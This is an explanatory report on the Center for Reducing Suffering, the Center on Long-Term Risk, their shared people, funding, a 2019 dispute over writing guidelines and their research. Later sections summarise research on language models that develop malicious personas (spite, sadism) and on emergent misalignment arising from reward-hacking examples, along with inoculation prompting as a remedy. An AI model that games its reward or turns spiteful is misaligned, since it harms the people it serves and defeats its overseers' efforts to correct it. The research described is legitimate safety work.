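# The Center for Reducing Suffering and its relations with the Center on Long-Term Risk and other suffering-focused groups

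## What are these organisations, and which people have they shared?

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are non-profit research groups that work to prevent futures containing suffering on an enormous scale. CLR, a London charity, began in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) and took its present name in March 2020. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded CRS in 2020. Both groups belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. They are part of a minority in the movement that puts reducing suffering first.

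### The basic ideas

Both groups study s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth to date. Suppose a future civilisation learns to make computer programs that can feel, and uses them as labour. Programs are easy to copy, so there could soon be trillions of these workers. If nobody with power cared about their distress, their total suffering could far exceed all the pain in human and animal history, even if no one was cruel.

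The two groups define s-risks a little differently. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* describes them as outcomes with astronomical amounts of intense suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, raising funds for 2023, described scenarios in which a significant fraction of future sentient beings live in intense misery they cannot escape. Taken literally, the first definition could cover outcomes that the second excludes. If a civilisation filled a galaxy and one inhabitant in a million lived in agony, the total suffering might exceed everything Earth has seen while the fraction stayed tiny. The difference is probably just phrasing, since CLR was describing the worst cases, but the term is loose. Baumann acknowledged this in September 2020 while answering questions on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. He wrote that s-risks can differ in severity by many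 orders of magnitude, and that a definition with a single threshold tends to hide this.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. It includes negative utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever leaves the least suffering, as well as pluralist views, on which other things matter too, and views that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. People sometimes equate the whole family with negative utilitarianism, which Baumann objected to in the same thread. Another forum user brought up a poll in which Baumann and Vinding had both answered that no amount of happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava. Baumann stood by his answer for a day, but thought he would have answered differently about a minute. So he lets happiness outweigh some terrible suffering, at least in choices about his own life.

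The case also rests on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. CRS argues that suffering matters equally whenever it happens and that most sentient beings, in expectation, will live in the long-term future, so efforts should focus there. The argument also requires that people today can influence that future in a predictable direction. CRS's founders did not treat this as obvious, and they warn in their statement of values that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more harm than they prevent.

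One can also worry about s-risks without holding a suffering-focused view. To explain this, Baumann borrowed two terms from David Althaus, a researcher at CLR. A person's "N-ratio" is the weight they give to suffering relative to happiness. Their "E-ratio" is how much happiness they expect the future to hold for each unit of suffering. Either a high N-ratio or a low E-ratio can be enough to make someone put s-risks first. Baumann guessed that values affect this choice more than forecasts do. He thought someone with his own factual beliefs but the values of William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, would probably not consider s-risks a top priority.

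S-risks partly overlap with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A permanent dystopia full of misery would count as both, but a painless extinction would count only as an existential risk.

### From a website to two organisations

In June 2006 Brian Tomasik put a collection of essays on utilitarianism online, and in 2008 he renamed it "Essays on Reducing Suffering". These dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, which Issa Rice started. On 11 July 2013 Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to find a name for a new organisation that would research future suffering. The organisation, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), started that same month. Tomasik was still working at Microsoft and left in October to concentrate on research.

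FRI was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss and German organisation, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) confirms. Its early work included moral theory, such as a 2017 text on tranquilism (roughly, the view that an experience is bad only insofar as it contains a craving for things to be different). It also included decision theory, such as Caspar Oesterheld's long paper of the same year on cooperation between agents in different universes.

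Two pieces of work brought s-risks to a wider audience of effective altruists. In September 2016 Althaus and Lukas Gloor published "Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering: A Neglected Priority". In June 2017 Max Daniel gave a talk in Boston at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series, under a title that called s-risks the worst existential risks. This framing was sensible because many in the audience already cared about existential risk, and it presented s-risks as a neglected part of that subject rather than a rival to it.

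FRI was still part of EAF when it became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. CLR's *Governance* entry on the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales dates the charity to 7 July 2021 and lists Effective Altruism Foundation as a previous name. CLR started to operate as an independent charity in late 2021. EAF ceased operations in 2025.

CRS began outside EAF. Its founders wrote in their *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* that they had officially set it up as an organisation that year. It has stayed small. In late 2026, CRS reported about three full-time staff in an appeal on its *Essay contest* page for $100,000 to hire one or two researchers.

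### The people

Baumann is the closest personal link between the two groups, and his connection is older than CRS. He wrote in 2020 that he had encountered arguments for suffering-focused ethics "from the start" because he was involved with German-speaking effective altruists, and he named EAF and FRI. In February 2018 he published "Using surrogate goals to deflect threats" on FRI's website. The paper is about giving an agent an extra goal that it does not much mind losing, so that anyone who threatens the agent will aim at that goal instead. He is best described as a contributor to FRI, because there is no good evidence that he was ever on its staff. His biography on CRS's *Team* page covers quantitative trading at Jane Street Capital and research on cooperative AI at University College London, but mentions no post at FRI.

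He took on a formal role at CLR after founding CRS. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry says he became a trustee on 1 December 2021, and he was still one of five in April 2026. CLR's *Transparency* (2021) also lists him as a trustee. Trustees are responsible for controlling a charity's work and management, so the role is more than honorary.

Baumann also helps decide who gets CLR's grants. The *CLR Fund*'s public list has 46 grant entries from September 2018 to March 2026, and he is named as a fund manager on 29 of them. Tomasik is named on 19, the last from December 2021. Two entries name both men, but for different payments. Every listed grant therefore had either CRS's co-founder or its present adviser among the people deciding. The managers decide by simple majority, so a manager named on a grant may not have voted for it.

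Tomasik has a smaller role at CRS, as an adviser. He has held it since at least November 2025, when an earlier version of CRS's team page said he contributed to its research in that role. His writing probably gives him more influence than the title suggests. Baumann listed Tomasik's essays among the things that had shaped his views, along with *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* and the writings of Vinding and Simon Knutsson.

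Knutsson, a Swedish philosopher, was a researcher at FRI before he broke with it. He now works part-time for CRS, writing specific texts for its website and commenting on his colleagues' texts. He has been associated with CRS since at least August 2023, when its communications manager shared a statement of Knutsson's moral views from CRS's website on the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* page.

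Vinding has no known post at FRI or CLR. He has a mathematics degree from the University of Copenhagen and wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications*, which came out the year he co-founded CRS. He left CRS in 2026. In *About*, on his own site, Vinding writes that he left to pursue independent research, and he links to a post with a fuller explanation. CRS hosted a question session for his new book, *Compassionate Purpose*, in May 2026, according to his EA Forum profile, *Magnus Vinding*. He was still listed first on CRS's team page in July, and his site had the news of his departure by November. He may have left between those months, or earlier if CRS was slow to update its page. The co-founder who remains at CRS sits on CLR's board.

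The rest of CRS's staff add little to the overlap. Teo Ajantaival was a CRS researcher in November 2025 but was no longer on the team page by July 2026. He studied psychology at the University of Helsinki and wrote a book on minimalist axiologies, theories of value that treat the good as the absence of the bad. His CRS biography lists no post at CLR, and neither do those of the people on the page in July 2026: Alistair Stewart (fundraising), David Veldran (writing), Zoé Roy-Stang (operations), Alistair Webster (communications) and Olivier Bertrand (an adviser who organises meetings in France). These biographies are short and could omit a fellowship or a few months of contract work, so they are decent evidence against shared staff, but not proof.

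| Person | At FRI or CLR | At CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias Baumann | Wrote for FRI's site, 2018; CLR Fund manager from 2021; CLR trustee from December 2021 | Co-founder, 2020 to present |
| Brian Tomasik | Central to FRI's founding, 2013; fund manager on grants from 2018 to 2021 | Adviser (by November 2025) |
| Simon Knutsson | Former FRI researcher | Part-time writer and reviewer (on the team page by November 2025) |
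| Magnus Vinding | No known post | Co-founder, 2020; left in 2026 |
| Teo Ajantaival | No known post | Researcher; off the team page by July 2026 |

### Money and legal ties

The 46 entries in the list of grants from CLR's fund do not mention CRS, Baumann, Vinding, Knutsson or Ajantaival, although two people close to CRS have helped to run the fund. The list also covers the years when the fund was called the EAF Fund. Three recipients are anonymous, but two of those grants paid for university courses and the third gave someone time to think about their career, so none of them looks like support for an organisation.

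The fund does give grants to charities, including $47,409 to Animal Ethics in 2020 and $39,200 to Wild Animal Initiative in 2019, both for work on wild animal suffering or welfare. It refuses to fund CLR and its affiliated projects because of the conflict of interest, and a similar concern would arise if Baumann had to judge an application from his own organisation. That cannot explain the whole gap, since CRS existed for some months before he became a manager. Another possible explanation is that CRS never applied.

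In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) said it depended entirely on individual donors, which is consistent with the grant list, and set out to raise $200,000 for its team. The CLR Fund once gave a larger amount, $251,060, in a single grant to the University of Michigan for research on bargaining between artificial agents. CLR has also had large institutional backers, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it over $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. When asked in 2020 where to donate, Baumann recommended both CLR and CRS.

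There is no sign that the two groups have ever been legally connected. CLR grew out of EAF, and CRS started separately. Neither group describes itself as the parent, branch or project of the other, and the previous names on CLR's charity record are all versions of EAF's name. The only formal tie is through Baumann's two posts at CLR, which he holds as an individual. Nothing in the public record suggests that CRS is entitled to a seat on CLR's board or that CLR has any say in how CRS is run.

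## Why did a second organisation for s-risks appear in 2020?

When Baumann and Vinding set up CRS, CLR already had a London office, a grant fund and a yearly budget of about $1 million. The founders wrote that they started another group because their open-ended research on reducing suffering would fill a gap. That reason is easier to understand given that EAF had narrowed its own work over the previous two years. EAF also fell out with Knutsson in 2019 over how people should write about suffering. Neither founder is known to have said that this quarrel led to CRS, and some of the evidence suggests it didn't, though one could easily read CRS as a product of it.

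### How EAF changed between 2018 and 2020

EAF used to run projects in global health, farm animal welfare and wild animal welfare, and it coordinated effective altruists in the German-speaking countries. It handed over the community work in 2018, and in January 2019 its wild animal project merged with another group and became independent. By the end of 2019, EAF described its mission as building a global community of researchers and professionals working on s-risks.

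The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) also changed its methods. In its plans for 2020, it explained that people worried about s-risks and those worried about existential risks had rarely worked together until 2018, even though both cared about AI. It thought its research had received less attention as a result. After asking others in the movement for feedback, EAF decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on preventing s-risks, and it encouraged others concerned about s-risks to do the same. EAF added that it considered the research more pressing anyway, so the change was not purely a concession.

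EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in late 2019, to make hiring easier and work with researchers there and in Oxford. It also adopted a research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI systems, written mainly by Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics. The agenda did not include several subjects that EAF still called very important, such as population ethics (roughly, how to value the existence of possible future beings), rights for sentient computer minds, and harm by sadistic or hateful people. Researchers could still choose these subjects, but EAF expected to cover only a small part of the whole list.

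Some people found the changes hard. EAF admitted that it had not foreseen how much the new strategy would alter its staff's daily work. It also heard complaints from people who thought it had not considered the move to London carefully.

The new name followed on 6 March 2020, after a search that began with over 600 ideas. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for a small group, and that people could easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It left "suffering" out of the name because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to link the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems, but it kept the focus on suffering in its tagline and mission statement. Leaving the word out of the name was sensible for a group that wanted to work with academics and AI researchers. But the main s-risk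 organisation was now putting less effort into arguing publicly for suffering-focused ethics, which left room for another group to do so.

### Two sets of writing guidelines

EAF was also trying to change how other people wrote. In March 2019, four people at EAF and FRI drafted guidelines for effective altruists who focus on future suffering, and a version from 10 September of that year survives. In *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that some readers might decide that causing human extinction would be a good deed. Such readers think the future will probably contain more bad than good, believe they should maximise expected value by their own lights even if common sense and most other people object, and take their ideas literally and act on them.

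EAF already discouraged people from acting alone against everyone else's judgement. It did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it saw as central to effective altruism. So it proposed instead to cut back on advocacy for the belief that the future will probably be bad.

In practice, EAF asked people to write about ways to reduce s-risks and to leave out how bad the future might be overall. It asked anyone who still wanted to discuss the deeper questions to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own view and, where appropriate, to mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. It also asked writers to use graphic descriptions of suffering only where their main point needed them. EAF wanted people to follow these guidelines in everything they made public, from personal blogs to scholarly publications. But it said that nobody should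 lie or distort their views, and that a writer who could not reconcile cooperation with honesty should choose honesty.

In response, Nick Beckstead wrote a companion set for people writing about existential risk. He was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked these writers to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering. He also asked them to avoid implying that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the view that future lives will be good on average.

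Beckstead wanted writers to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms when it seemed helpful and the audience was receptive. He put this request in bold because it mattered especially to EAF. Those who endorsed his guidelines included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Like EAF, he told writers to put truth before cooperation if the two conflicted.

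The arrangement was mutual, but Beckstead mostly asked people to add something to what they wrote, while EAF also asked them to hold something back. Holding back the claim that the future will be bad hardly limits someone designing ways to stop AI systems from fighting, but it severely limits a philosopher whose work is about whether that claim is true.

### Knutsson's objections

Knutsson was a philosopher of this kind. He was a doctoral student at Stockholm University, still listed on FRI's website, and a journal had recently accepted his paper "The World Destruction Argument". Critics of negative utilitarianism often object that it would support destroying the world to end suffering. Knutsson replied that classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being, has a similar problem, because it would support killing everyone if happier beings would replace them.

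Stefan Torges, a co-director of EAF, sent Knutsson both sets of guidelines on 18 July 2019. In the message, which Knutsson (2019) later quoted, Torges acknowledged that EAF would promote s-risks and pessimism about the future less, but said that widely read authors would take its perspective into account more. EAF had already commented on Ord's forthcoming book and on important articles by 80,000 Hours. Beckstead had also invited people to a research retreat that EAF hosted in May. On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper. Knutsson said no, and on 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did.

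That same month, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, that was $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work, and that such speculative work on suffering could be counterproductive if people did not communicate about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that different value systems share.

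Knutsson published his criticism on 16 October. He had started the essay in 2017 and shown an earlier version to the people who wrote the guidelines in 2018, so his unhappiness with the movement was older than this dispute. He wrote that he did not mean to accuse anyone at EAF or FRI of malicious intentions, and that Torges seemed to be a nice person who wanted to help.

Knutsson's main charge was that people were using money and connections to suppress ideas about ethics. He understood that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded, and he gathered that following them would probably help him get funding. He also objected to private approaches. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other co-director, told him about a conversation with a forum user who was about to post about Knutsson's paper. Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

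EAF replied publicly that both sets of guidelines would make discussion of the long-term future more balanced. It said that most of the community members it had consulted were in favour, and that nuanced arguments would win over more effective altruists anyway. This is a fair defence of advice to people who want to persuade, but it does not really answer Knutsson's complaint about scholarship, because philosophers also need to be free to defend views that put people off. The instruction to choose honesty helps only partly, since a writer can follow it and still say nothing about such views.

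Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. He pointed out that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had themselves promoted moral views that critics say could justify killing, and he suspected that they also wanted less competition for their own ethics. EAF said it felt responsible for ensuring that people who became interested in s-risks through its writings shared its commitment against violence. Vollmer and colleagues knew of no case of wrongful aggression, and they wrote that careful communication would bring better access to donors, talented people and AI researchers. So EAF did have motives besides preventing violence, but it stated them openly to the people who received the guidelines.

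Knutsson was mostly right about secrecy, and EAF conceded much of this. Both sets of guidelines had circulated privately, with a request to ask before sharing them further. In an early version of its plans, which survives as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), EAF was still waiting to hear whether Beckstead's supporters wanted to publish his set. EAF decided in December 2019 to publish its own, and it linked to both sets from its plans. It acknowledged that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published sooner.

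### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

This is the most serious of Knutsson's suspicions, and nobody has settled it. He wrote that a conversation with a manager at EAF had given him the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He then asked both organisations. According to the exchange he put online (Knutsson, 2019), Open Philanthropy's communications officer answered twice that it had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson (2019) also reported that Torges first told him he could not share further information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue.

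EAF came closest to an answer in its plans for 2020, where it said it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The grant's stated purpose also points this way, so the guidelines probably helped EAF get it. But a funder may prefer grantees who communicate carefully without making a deal to pay them to keep quiet about an idea, and there is no public evidence of such a deal.

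It is also unclear how much Beckstead shaped EAF's text. The passage against violence is almost identical in the two documents, and EAF credited him with its examples. EAF also suggested that writers cite his doctoral thesis, which argues that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, but neither organisation would say whether he had asked for this. Knutsson could no longer open the July version he had objected to, and EAF would not send it to him. He thought EAF might have softened the wording by September.

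EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 but postponed this by a few months, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports that, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, CLR had extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough review during that year.

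It is unclear whether that review took place. CLR was still cautious at the end of the year, when its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) said that its care in communicating about s-risks limited its tools for outreach. There is no known announcement that CLR has since revised or dropped the guidelines. They may have lapsed, or CLR may still follow them informally.

### The case for a separate organisation

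The idea of a second group came up publicly during discussion of the guidelines. In a comment on EAF's plans on the EA Forum, one reader welcomed Beckstead's guidelines but thought they were harder on suffering-focused writers. The commenter argued that people who give happiness and suffering equal weight should already worry about astronomical suffering and could easily mention it, whereas suffering-focused writers had to undermine the case for their own values. This criticism was slightly too harsh on Beckstead, who had also asked longtermists to flag their assumption that creating many flourishing generations is highly valuable.

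The commenter then suggested that two organisations might be best, with EAF working on s-risks and emphasising moral uncertainty while another group emphasised suffering-focused views. The commenter added that there had been talk of such a group, but did not name it or the people involved. The timing makes it plausible that this was CRS, but that is a guess. EAF defended the guidelines in its reply and did not take up the suggestion.

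The commenter also asked how far the guidelines went. EAF thought it seemed fine to argue that people should work on things other than extinction risks. It was more wary of advocacy for voluntary human extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing. A group that wanted to argue for suffering-focused ethics could therefore do so fairly freely even under EAF's rules.

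In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* (2020), the founders justified the organisation on the grounds that its open-ended research programme filled an important gap. They had only recently started paying researchers and wanted £60,000 to hire one or two more people and build up about a year's reserves. They were also considering a project on whether to start advocating moral concern for artificial minds, one of the subjects that had not fitted EAF's agenda.

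The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) says in its strategic plan that most research on improving the long-term future concerns existential risk or AI safety. CRS thinks the suffering-focused perspective deserves priority in its own right and that people have often neglected it, though it counts some of CLR's work among the exceptions. It also takes no position on how best to influence powerful AI, because it is unsure whether, when and in what form such systems will emerge, and it wants to avoid focusing too narrowly on specific scenarios. It hopes to reach a broader set of people and give them reasons to take suffering seriously.

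CRS has updated this plan since 2020, so the wording may not be original. But it fits what the founders wrote in the fundraiser, and much of it is work that EAF had decided to do less of. The founders do not mention the guidelines in either the plan or the fundraiser. They also commit CRS to cooperating with people who have other priorities, which is close to what EAF had been asking for.

Baumann's dealings with EAF make a protest look unlikely. EAF thanked him for feedback on the same plans in which it defended the guidelines. In early 2020 he published an article on malevolent people in power with David Althaus, one of the four people who wrote the guidelines. CLR later announced that it was extending the guidelines, in a review that also listed Baumann as a board member. He may have disagreed with the guidelines, but he still helped to run the organisation. The change of strategy is a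 more likely cause than the quarrel, because the new strategy left out subjects that CRS's founders wanted to work on. Vinding's motives are harder to judge, since he does not appear in the published accounts of the dispute. CRS later took on Knutsson, so it was at least willing to work with one of EAF's strongest critics.

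## What do CRS and CLR have in common, and where do they differ?

CRS and CLR both prioritize preventing s-risks. CRS argues publicly for the values that lead people to this priority, while CLR mostly takes the priority as given and studies how AI systems could come to cause suffering. The two groups have influenced each other's research, and in 2026 CRS began to shift its focus towards AI as well.

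### How people arrive at the priority

Althaus's two ratios make the difference clearer. Suppose that, if civilisation survives, the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering, so the E-ratio is 10. A donor can fund either a survival project or a prevention project. The survival project raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, which adds 10 units of expected happiness and 1 unit of expected suffering. The prevention project doesn't change the chance of survival but removes 2 units of expected suffering.

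A donor with an N-ratio of 1 gives happiness and suffering equal weight, so the survival project is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the prevention project is worth 2. This donor prefers survival. For a donor with an N-ratio of 5, survival is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and prevention is worth 2 × 5 = 10, so this donor prefers prevention. The second donor still thinks the future is good on balance (1,000 − 500 = 500), so people can put s-risks first without being pessimists. A gloomier forecast can have the same effect. If the future held 1,000 units each of happiness and suffering, the E-ratio would be 1, the survival project would add 10 units of both, and even the donor with an N-ratio of 1 would choose prevention.

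The answer also depends on how much suffering the prevention project can remove. If it removed only half a unit, the donor with an N-ratio of 5 would go back to funding survival. CRS's work on ethics is about the N-ratio, while CLR's research is mostly about what could cause s-risks and how much anyone can do about them.

Baumann guessed that values matter more than forecasts because he had the impression that people agree more about the facts than about values. In his experience, many people who prioritise suffering accept some of the arguments for optimism about the future. If he is right, arguing about values could win over more people than better forecasts would.

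Of the 28 texts summarised on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Publications* page, 15 are about suffering-focused ethics. In one, Vinding questions the common idea that happiness can "outweigh" suffering. He argues that it isn't clear what outweighing means or what justifies it, so anyone who relies on the idea should explain it. In 2020, a forum user objected to Baumann that people accept suffering in exchange for happiness all the time, for example when they drink alcohol and expect a hangover. Baumann answered that accepting pain for your own later pleasure is different from making one person suffer for another's pleasure, which many people find harder to justify.

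CLR has not dropped moral philosophy completely. Its 2020 research list included four instalments of Lukas Gloor's series on moral anti-realism, roughly the view that there are no objective moral facts. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, who now leads CLR's conceptual research, also argues for the values behind prioritising s-risks. He points out that many moral views treat severe suffering as something to prevent, even though they disagree about what is good. Someone unsure which view is right might therefore choose s-risk work as a safe option. DiGiovanni cites both Vinding and Baumann, so CLR has drawn on the work of CRS's founders.

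### Malevolent people and malevolent AI

The clearest joint work is "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", which Althaus (then at CLR) and Baumann (CRS) published in early 2020. They looked for ways to keep people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits out of power. Dictators with such traits were involved in some of history's worst catastrophes, and similar people could do far more damage with advanced AI or other powerful technology. One proposal was to develop tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat, and use them to screen candidates for posts such as head of government or chief executive. The tests need to resist cheating because malevolent people are often good at deceiving others.

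The paper quickly affected CLR's plans. In its review of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) wrote that the paper had created a new cause area for CLR and others. It made malevolence its second focus for 2021, after conflict between AI systems. It also extended the question from people to machines by asking how an AI system could come to want suffering. CLR decided that it needed to understand the area better before making many grants.

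CLR's empirical work now centres on something close to that question. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, CLR explains that it worries mainly about agential s-risks, in which suffering is created deliberately. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a language model, and CLR studies malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. In mid-2026 it decided to narrow this work further, to malevolent personas. The 2020 paper was probably one source of this agenda, though not the only one. CLR's empirical work at first concentrated on suffering that results from conflict, and only later included other motives for causing suffering.

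### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Baumann's 2018 essay on surrogate goals also links him to CLR's other main agenda. For example, a company's AI might guard a factory worth 100, and a rival might demand a payment of 40 and threaten to destroy the factory, which would cost the rival 5. The company can prepare by making its AI care about a worthless statue exactly as much as it does about the factory. The rival can then threaten the statue instead.

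| Outcome | Company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pays | −40 | +40 |
| The AI refuses and the rival destroys the factory | −100 | −5 |
| The AI refuses and the rival destroys the statue | 0 | −5 |

Suppose the AI pays 80% of the time, whichever object is under threat. The company expects to lose 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 without the statue, but only 32 with it. The rival expects to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 31 in both cases, so it has no reason to insist on threatening the factory. If the statue is slightly cheaper to destroy, the rival will prefer to threaten the statue.

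This only works if the AI responds to both threats in the same way. If it paid just half the time to save the statue, the rival would expect 17.5 and go back to threatening the factory. If it paid more readily, threats would become more profitable and the company might face more of them. The rival also has to believe that the AI cares about the statue.

Baumann was an early developer of surrogate goals, but it is unclear whether he was their sole originator, because Caspar Oesterheld was a researcher at FRI from 2016 to 2018 and was working on closely related ideas. In 2020 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, both then at Duke University, presented a paper on "safe Pareto improvements". CLR listed the paper among its research for that year and credited Oesterheld with some of the concepts.

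A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining turns out. Surrogate goals are one example. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes another situation where such a change could help. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before finding out that the demands are incompatible.

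Suppose, for example, that a fight would leave each side with 10% of the resource. The AIs could agree in advance to settle any clash in a less destructive way that leaves each with 30%. Neither would have to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. But the agreement must not give either side a reason to demand more than it otherwise would, because then clashes could become more common and someone could end up worse off.

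DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that this approach is unusually robust because it makes conflict less costly without shifting bargaining power. He doesn't assume that AIs will adopt it unprompted, since they or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule it out, or behave in ways that give others less reason to agree.

CLR has been drafting policies on this for AI companies since 2025. At a workshop in February 2026, outside guests advised it to clarify the concepts further and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. It published a new agenda in April adopting this advice. By mid-year CLR reported that a lack of researchers was holding the work back, and it planned a training programme for August to bring in more people.

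### The two programmes in late 2026

CLR's current research is mostly on personas and safe Pareto improvements. Much of the persona work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists three papers on this that CLR researchers wrote or contributed to. One found that emergent misalignment can result from examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. Another found that it can occur even when the training data contain no misbehaviour.

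CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later when nobody asks. Anthropic found that the technique helped in its own tests, which is good evidence that CLR's work is useful to AI developers. But large companies now work on the same problem, so CLR's contribution may matter less there than on subjects such as spitefulness, which few others study. CLR has tested whether training models on games where one side's gain is the other's loss makes them spiteful, but had not published the results by the end of 2025.

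CLR also funds some research outside these agendas. It launched a research affiliates program in June 2026, and four researchers had joined by November. Affiliates choose their own topics and receive a salary, a research manager and a renewable one-year contract. The program accepts only researchers whose work aims to reduce s-risks, and it particularly welcomes work on agential s-risks (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Research Affiliates Program*, 2026).

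CRS has a wider range than CLR. It works on suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and cause prioritisation (comparing problems to decide where effort would do the most good), and its writers have covered electoral politics, wild animals and careers. CLR seems to see this breadth as useful. At the start of 2026, in *Announcing the CLR Fundamentals Program*, CLR advised people interested in s-risks beyond its priority areas to consider CRS's introductory fellowship. Winston Oswald-Drummond, who had worked at CRS, once ran CLR's introductory fellowship.

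CRS's interest in AI and space governance has grown quickly. In December 2025, it listed neither subject among its aims for 2026. It then published a series of posts on AI, including one in April on whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI at all. In July it published *The case for suffering-focused AI governance*, which calls for research on how laws, institutions and norms around AI could reduce suffering. Some of this research would involve checking whether existing proposals, which people often justify by national security or extinction risk, also reduce suffering. CRS is particularly concerned that AI governance may overlook animals and artificial minds.

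The Center for Reducing Suffering plans to start a working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange in January 2027. It also hopes to hire researchers through its $100,000 appeal, which runs until March 2027. They would find and develop ways to reduce s-risks through AI or space governance.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's new turn towards AI doesn't strictly contradict its strategic plan, in which it declines to take a position on how best to influence AI. A group can think AI is important without knowing what to do about it, and the new researchers would start by looking for good interventions. CRS has also kept work on space in the programme, so AI isn't its only focus.

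In practice, though, it is a sizeable bet. CRS has the equivalent of about three full-time staff, so one or two new hires would make up between a quarter and two fifths of the team. One reason the plan gives for staying agnostic is uncertainty about *whether* powerful AI will emerge, which is hard to reconcile with a mission statement that singles out advanced AI. CRS should probably update this part of the plan and explain what would make it choose one approach to AI over another.

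### Staff and budgets

CLR is much larger than CRS. In November 2026 it listed nine staff and four affiliates, and eight summer fellows had worked there that year. CRS has shrunk since November 2025, when it had seven people doing the work of about five full-time staff (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025).

CRS is also cheap to run. It spent £89,938.57 from January to October 2024, according to its *2024 Financial Report* (2024), and 99% of this went on salaries and paid trial tasks for applicants. In late 2025 it put its usual yearly budget at about $125,000 and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. When a forum user asked how seven people could live on so little, a co-founder replied that many worked part-time, pay was moderate and he did not need a regular salary himself.

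CLR planned to spend $1.83 million in 2021, when it expected to have the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff. It cut its budget in 2023 because of a funding shortfall. For 2026 it asked donors for $400,000 to complete its budget and keep a year's reserves. That gap alone was twice what CRS expected to spend that year.

### Can either group know that it is helping?

Cluelessness is a problem for both groups. If CLR published research on what makes AI systems sadistic, developers could use it to make safer systems, but a malicious person could use it to build a cruel one. The research might also help humanity settle space sooner, which could lead to more happiness and more suffering. If nobody can weigh these possibilities even roughly, nobody can say whether the research reduces suffering in expectation. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty, where people can still make a sensible guess.

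These doubts led to a change of leadership at CLR in January 2025. Jesse Clifton, its executive director and the main author of its 2019 research agenda, announced that he was stepping down. He wrote that he had become increasingly convinced by arguments for cluelessness about efforts to reduce s-risks (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The other researchers on the conceptual team (DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé) had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board, which included Baumann, had not.

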